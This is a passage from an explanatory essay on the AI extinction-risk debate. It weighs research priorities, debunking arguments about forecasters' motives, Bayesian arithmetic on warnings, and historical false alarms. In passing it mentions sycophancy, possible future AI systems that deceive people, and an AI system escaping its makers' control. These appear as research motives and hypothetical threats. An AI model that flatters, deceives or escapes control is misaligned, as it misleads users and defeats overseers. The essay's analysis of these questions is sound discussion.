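| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

The companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation, but the share of their research on accuracy was twice that of the universities. Commercial incentives explain this difference better than fear of extinction does. Customers complain about wrong answers, whereas a paper showing that a product spreads misinformation mainly helps the company's critics and their lawyers.

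The numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The search also counts some work inspired by fear of extinction as research on present harms. Its keywords for behaviour include "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which alignment researchers study partly because they worry about future systems that deceive people.

Alignment work is an equally poor measure of concern about extinction. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that this work, which includes training models on people's ratings, helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Companies would have paid for much of it even if none of their staff feared a catastrophe.

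Universities also neglect the risky uses, though they have fewer products to sell and most of their departments have little interest in extinction. Part of the reason may be that companies hold the records of what people ask their chatbots and what goes wrong, and rarely share them. Companies may also study these problems without publishing the results, in which case a count of public papers would miss that work.

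To show that work on extreme risks displaces work on ordinary ones, someone would have to track where money and staff go. Microsoft, for example, disbanded an AI ethics team in March 2023 during general layoffs, and there was no public sign that the money went to preventing extinction. Strauss and colleagues, who belong to a project on the harms of commercial AI, want companies to give outside researchers more data on how AI systems behave in use. That data would also help researchers who study extinction.

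The competition is clearer in philanthropy. Coefficient Giving funds both malaria prevention and AI safety, so its staff and donors have to decide how much each should get. Effective altruists who moved from fighting poverty to preventing extinction made the same choice with their careers. Work on ordinary problems lost money and people as a result, even if those choices were right. But other factors have a much larger effect on total spending. International health aid fell in 2025 mainly because the American government cut its contribution, for reasons unrelated to fear of extinction.

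### Problems that both camps share

Work on extinction risk and work on present harms could also help each other. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. A company that can't stop its chatbot from inventing legal cases, for instance, has little reason to think it could control a much more capable system. Laws that let inspectors into AI companies would help with both present harms and extinction risk.

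In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for such overlaps in 3,550 papers. About half came from the two main conferences on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms. The rest were AI safety papers, mostly from the websites of research groups. One author read the titles and abstracts and sorted the papers by the risks they discussed and the remedies they proposed.

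Researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody could explain, misleading tests, secrecy about training data, malicious use and weak regulation, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that would help someone contest a loan decision, for example, while safety researchers wanted to know whether a model was pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend.

Only ethics researchers gave much attention to software that manages workers, unequal environmental damage, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. These subjects would lose most if money moved from ethics to safety, because hardly any safety researchers would take them up.

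Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to measure how similar the papers' wording was in each year. The two fields' wording grew more alike, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. If worry about extinction were pulling researchers away from present harms, we might have expected the wording to diverge. But the authors caution that people increasingly write with AI tools, which could make all papers sound alike. Similar wording also can't show how much research on bias would exist if nobody had worried about extinction.

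They describe four ways the two camps can deal with each other: attacking each other, avoiding each other, coexisting politely at the same conferences, and working together on shared problems while being open about their disagreements. They favour the last, which seems sensible for problems such as misleading tests. But it won't help a government decide whether to halt the development of superhuman AI, because the camps disagree about whether the danger is real.

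Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think both sides of the usual argument overlook resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by people and organisations than by what the technology can do. In their view, many AI executives ignore these limits, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people understand the limits well but use them to protect existing institutions from change, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to reform those institutions.

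They don't measure spending on resilience, and they were announcing a new organisation that will study it, so calling it "most neglected" is partly a pitch. Others are also working on it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience programme for American infrastructure, where they think companies are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. But the claim that resilience is neglected fits Liu and colleagues' argument that researchers study dramatic hazards and overlook the weaknesses that make them deadly.

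Dividing effort into work on extinction and work on everything else can also be misleading, because resilience can help with both. An electricity company that can still run its grid by hand is better protected against a software fault, a criminal with an AI hacking tool, and an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. It has little protection against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which could kill everyone whatever precautions the company had taken. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely will still want to spend most of the money on preventing such an AI from being built.

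## Whether appeal and past false alarms count against a warning

Anyone choosing between stronger electricity grids and AI safety research needs some idea of how likely a dangerous AI is. Most people can't work that out for themselves, so they rely on warnings from people who have studied the subject. Critics say these warnings should be discounted because people enjoy giving them and because similar ones have been wrong before.

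### Where a belief comes from

Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler, who hated smoking, donated his own money to the research. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry was quick to bring this up. The philosopher Maarten Boudry tells the story in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). The story illustrates the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief merely by where it came from, because smoking causes cancer regardless of who discovered the link.

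The more careful claim in a debunking argument is that a belief deserves less trust if its cause has little to do with its truth. In the case of AI, the claim is that some people would believe in doom whether or not it were coming. Boudry thinks such arguments are often good ones. When a cup spells out messages on a Ouija board, the people at the séance are moving it with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. Ghosts might still exist, but anyone who knows this has no reason to treat the messages as evidence of ghosts. Boudry thinks the origin of a belief is irrelevant only when there is strong independent evidence for the belief, as there is for the harm from smoking.

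Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, illustrates the limits of such an argument with a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right about half the time. Tracing a belief to the toy removes a reason for holding it but doesn't show that it is false. That would require an "anti-reliable" source, one that is wrong much more often than right, and Klement sees little reason to think that even wishful thinking is that bad. So a critic who traces a forecast of extinction to a love of excitement has a reason to ignore the forecast, but not to think humanity is safe.

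### What excitement does to a warning

Suppose experts consider 1,000 possible catastrophes, of which 100 are real dangers and 900 are harmless. Before hearing any warnings, a listener should give each a 10% chance of being real. The experts warn about 90% of the real dangers and 30% of the harmless ones, which makes 90 correct warnings and 270 false alarms. Since 90 of the 360 warnings are correct, hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 25%.

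Now suppose the experts find catastrophe so exciting that they warn about 80% of the harmless cases. They still give 90 correct warnings, but now there are 720 false alarms, and a warning raises the listener's belief only to 11%. If *f* is the share of harmless cases that the experts warn about, the general formula is

P(real | warning) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*)

The result falls below 10% only if *f* is above 90%. The experts would then be warning about harmless things more often than about dangerous ones, and few critics would claim that.

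These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI researchers. Showing that people enjoy the subject does not establish that *f* is 80% rather than 35%, and much of the psychological evidence suggests that people avoid thinking about extinction.

Warnings also count for more when they are independent. With *f* at 30%, two independent warnings would raise the listener's belief to 50%. But many of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had read the same books and talked to one another, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent warnings would be.

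All this applies to testimony, where the listener believes something because an expert says it. When the expert also gives an argument, the listener can examine it, and the expert's motives don't make it any better or worse. For example, Thorstad's motives have no bearing on whether his algebra about the value of reducing risk is correct.

Hardly anyone can check every step of an argument about AI, so most people still take some of it on trust. A reader commented below Boudry's article that if a clever person could build an equally strong case for either side, but only people on one side want to, listeners will hear many good arguments for that side and few against it. Excitement could influence the debate in this way without making any single argument weaker, so a listener should also ask who has looked for counterarguments.

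### Showing that someone is biased

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, the man in the next seat says Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. Discounting his opinion is reasonable, but less so if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. A good debunking argument therefore has to show that something tends to bias judgments of this kind and that it applies to this person, and there must be no known influence that cancels it out.

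Critics of AI warnings often overlook that many of the people who give them love technology and would like to live in the future it promises. Yudkowsky had early hopes for superhuman AI and would presumably have been delighted to find that it was safe. This doesn't prove that he is unbiased, but it gave him a reason to want the warnings to be wrong.

People who confess that a bias made them overrate a danger may be wrong about the cause, even when their account is believable. People are bad at detecting their own biases by introspection, as Ballantyne notes, and someone who has changed their mind may be too ready to blame the old belief on a weakness. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* gives one such believable account. It describes how work in mathematics and computer science had already brought wealth, fun, respect and power, leaving "cosmic significance" as "the only thing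 left for me to desire", which a chance to save the universe would provide.

Ballantyne also rejects the easier method of inferring that someone must be biased because they are wrong but neither stupid nor ignorant. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss everyone who disagrees with them.

### Sceptics have motives too

Sceptics may also have motives for their beliefs. Expecting the world to continue is more comfortable, and people with shares in AI companies would lose money if governments stopped the technology. A scientist who talks about machines taking over also risks ridicule. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI work, reports that most people first react to the subject with a mixture of "ridicule, denial and disbelief". *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* begins with self-interest and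 avoids imagery that might remind listeners of science fiction. It also acknowledges that there are rational arguments for scepticism.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. Suppose experts reassure the public about 80% of the harmless cases and 20% of the real dangers. In 1,000 cases, 20 of the 740 reassurances are mistaken, so hearing one lowers the listener's belief from 10% to under 3%. If comfort or money leads the experts to reassure people about 70% of the real dangers instead, hearing a reassurance lowers the belief only to about 9%. A listener who discounts both warnings and reassurances ends up close to the original 10% and has to look at the arguments.

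People seldom discount both. Psychologists have found that most of us see bias in others much more readily than in ourselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who supported it did. People judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, and biased reasoning feels the same as any other. Ballantyne compares this to flying a small plane at high altitude, where lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's judgment without her noticing. However clear her thinking seems, she needs an oxygen detector before she can trust her fuel calculations. He concludes that we can justifiably debunk our opponents less often than we would like.

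One critic of warnings about AI seems to take a similar view. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, the critic lists various motives for "AI fear mongering", but then admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

### What the two sides disagree about

If the two sides wanted different things, arguing about the issues might achieve little. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and premises, including unstated ones. They then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different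 speaker, and looked for where the two clashed. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain even if the two speakers settled all their others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with people's AI assistants protecting them from hostile systems much as spam filters block junk email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superhuman AI to a perpetual motion machine, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

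Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers believe what they say. Someone could still hold a forecast because it is exciting or comforting, and motives can influence forecasts most because nobody can check them yet. But the results suggest that the two sides have something to investigate besides each other's character. The guests on one podcast aren't typical of everyone in the debate, and some of the language models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in the debate. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but this tested how well the models extracted arguments, not how well they classified the clashes between them.

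### The lifecycle of an apocalypse

The other reason for discounting warnings is their track record. In *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 sums up the usual argument that people once feared books would ruin our memories and television would stop us reading, yet the world has thrived. LeCun has compared fear of AI to old fears about coffee.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, gave a more serious version in April 2026, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He thinks that popular forecasts of technological doom go through much the same stages:

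1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound.
2. Some of them explain how it could happen within a decade or two. This takes looser assumptions, which the careful ones admit.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and leave out the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

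Landau-Taylor thinks this began after the First World War. Educated Victorians knew that coal might run out one day, but the public didn't worry about it. In his view, the usual trick is to move from saying an apocalypse is possible to saying it is coming soon. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He wants people to judge each warning on its technical merits and reject any argument with missing steps.

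The essay makes mistakes of its own, such as calling Clement Attlee the British prime minister in 1932. He was then Labour's deputy leader, as Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) correctly describes him, and did not become prime minister until 1945. Hansard records him moving the motion in that November's disarmament debate. The essay's examples therefore need checking against other evidence.

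### Five old forecasts

In that debate Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, said that "the bomber will always get through". Many people expected bombing to end civilisation in the next war. In 1937 British planners assumed that Germany might bomb the country for 60 days and kill 600,000 people. Time's *Last Trumpet* reports that in 1938 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane compared two earlier bombing campaigns. In 1917 and 1918, German aeroplanes killed 837 people in England with 71 tons of bombs, or about 12 people per ton. In March 1938, 41 tons killed about 1,300 people in Barcelona, or about 32 per ton. In the war that followed, Germany dropped around 71,000 tonnes on Britain. At Barcelona's rate, those bombs would have killed more than 2 million people, but they killed about 60,000, less than one per tonne.

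Part of the reason is that the British had prepared shelters, evacuated children and built radar. By contrast, the planners greatly underestimated homelessness. They correctly predicted that air forces would attack cities but misjudged the scale. But seven years after Haldane's comparison, a single bomb killed more people in Hiroshima than all the bombing of Britain had, so the forecasters had some reason to fear ever deadlier weapons.

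Forecasts of what a nuclear war would do are harder to judge, because they can't be proved wrong until there is one. Landau-Taylor describes how people first feared the blasts, then worldwide radiation, and then nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight and crops fail. He thinks events have discredited the nuclear-winter models. Some of the theory's supporters had predicted that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells would rise high into the atmosphere in 1991, but it stayed low. However, smoke from Canadian wildfires did reach the stratosphere in 2017, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further, as the theory predicts, although it cleared sooner than expected. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between America and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Other scientists think burning cities would produce much less soot,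 so the theory is disputed rather than refuted.

*The Population Bomb* (1968) supports Landau-Taylor best. In it, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines that decade killed a few million. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the average person has more to eat. Ehrlich's warning doesn't deserve the credit, because plant breeders had been working on better wheat since the 1940s. Fear of overpopulation also did harm, because it helped to justify a campaign between 1975 and 1977 in which India's government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force.

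*The Limits to Growth* (1972), often grouped with Ehrlich's book, made a different forecast. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. If nothing important changed, the model showed growth continuing past 2000 and then collapse sometime in the twenty-first century. It is too early to call that forecast wrong, though metals have proved far more plentiful than the pessimists of the time feared. Landau-Taylor says the normal operation of industry solved the pollution problem, but adds that most wealthy countries made companies install the necessary equipment, which sounds more like a warning that worked.

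Grey goo is the idea that tiny machines could copy themselves until they had consumed every living thing. The engineer Eric Drexler described it in 1986, and in 2004 he co-wrote a paper explaining that useful nanotechnology wouldn't need such machines. Landau-Taylor counts it among the fears that never became popular, so it is a poor test of his lifecycle, but it is more relevant to the record of the field that now warns about AI. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed AI. He gave no date, so nobody can call this a failed prediction, but few people would rank the dangers that way today.

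### Warnings that worked

Some dangers go away because people act on the warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Someone who noticed only that the disaster never came might mistake the warning for a false alarm.

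The year 2000 computer bug is a less clear case. Critics of the huge repair effort point out that countries which spent little also had few problems. But the fault was real. In Sheffield, it made a hospital computer miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome.

Anyone can excuse a failed forecast by saying that people acted in time, so the excuse is convincing only if someone can point to the action and show how it removed the danger. This is easy for the ozone layer, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. The excuse doesn't fit Ehrlich's forecast, because he had said that action would come too late.

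Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. About a third of the risks turned out to be real, and for another third the evidence was still uncertain. Only four cases met the researchers' test for a genuine false alarm, including the American swine flu scare of 1976, in which the government's response led to some deaths. Four is a strikingly low number given that critics of regulation had chosen most of the examples.

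But it is too low for judging warnings in general, because Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it. They therefore left out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents. Their chapter also appeared in a European Environment Agency report that favours precaution, and none of the cases was about the end of the world.

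Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, objects to the whole method of arguing from a list of false alarms. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, and anyone can use those cases to argue the opposite. To get anything from the record, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored warnings, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so or could. (He adds that coffee is a bad example anyway. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and sometimes they did.)

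A critic can answer that coffee and tobacco are irrelevant, and that forecasts of technology destroying civilisation have failed every time. This is a better argument, though a few failures can't justify much confidence. Under a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed, if something has failed to happen on all of *n* occasions, the chance that it happens on the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Five failures give 1 in 7, and a hundred give about 1%. The rule favours the forecasters, because it assumes at the start that they are as likely to be right as wrong. Even so, past failures alone are not enough to justify putting the risk from AI at one in a million.

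### Near misses and missing survivors

Alexander gives another example in an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. A cautious friend says that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams of a drug is safe. That dose turns out to be safe, and so do 250 and 500 milligrams, though the friend objects each time. By then nobody is listening to him, and 1,000 milligrams is fatal. Alexander concludes that a warning that something might happen now, and will happen eventually, isn't a failed prediction just because it hasn't happened yet. But if the friend gave each dose a 50% chance of being fatal, the three safe doses should count against him, since by his estimate there was only a 1 in 8 chance that all three would be safe. Similarly, people who feared in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release should have learned something when it turned out not to be, but they shouldn't have concluded that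 every later model would be safe.

A disaster that nearly happened is also evidence of danger. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Someone who counts only nuclear wars would miss this incident. Even a long period without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

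Forecasts of extinction pose a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to record that one was right. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues that because humanity has never died out, estimates of the threat from technology should "start from zero", though it concedes that this is only mild comfort. But survivors would find the same record however high the risk had been.

Suppose forecasters predict extinction on 1,000 planets, and the danger is imaginary on half of them but real on the rest, where it has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Afterwards, about 750 planets still have inhabitants, who can all say that the forecasters were wrong. Yet about 250 of those surviving planets, or a third, had been in real danger. Survival is some evidence of safety, since the share that had been in danger is a third among the survivors and a half among all the planets, but it is much weaker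 evidence than a perfect record of false alarms would suggest.

This defence doesn't cover smaller disasters. Many people would have survived and remembered the famines that Ehrlich predicted. If technologies often came close to wiping us out, we would also expect several past disasters to have killed half of humanity, and none has. That is a reason to doubt high risk estimates for technologies we have had for a long time, but it is weak evidence about one that nobody has built yet.

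Researchers can check forecasters' accuracy on events short of extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from the 2022 tournament in which specialists gave extinction a much higher chance than people with strong general forecasting records did. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, the general forecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and the specialists gave 24.6%. The specialists were more accurate on AI, but across all the answered questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicts no change. That rule would also be right about extinction until extinction happened. The most accurate forecasters were as worried about extinction as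 the least accurate. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.
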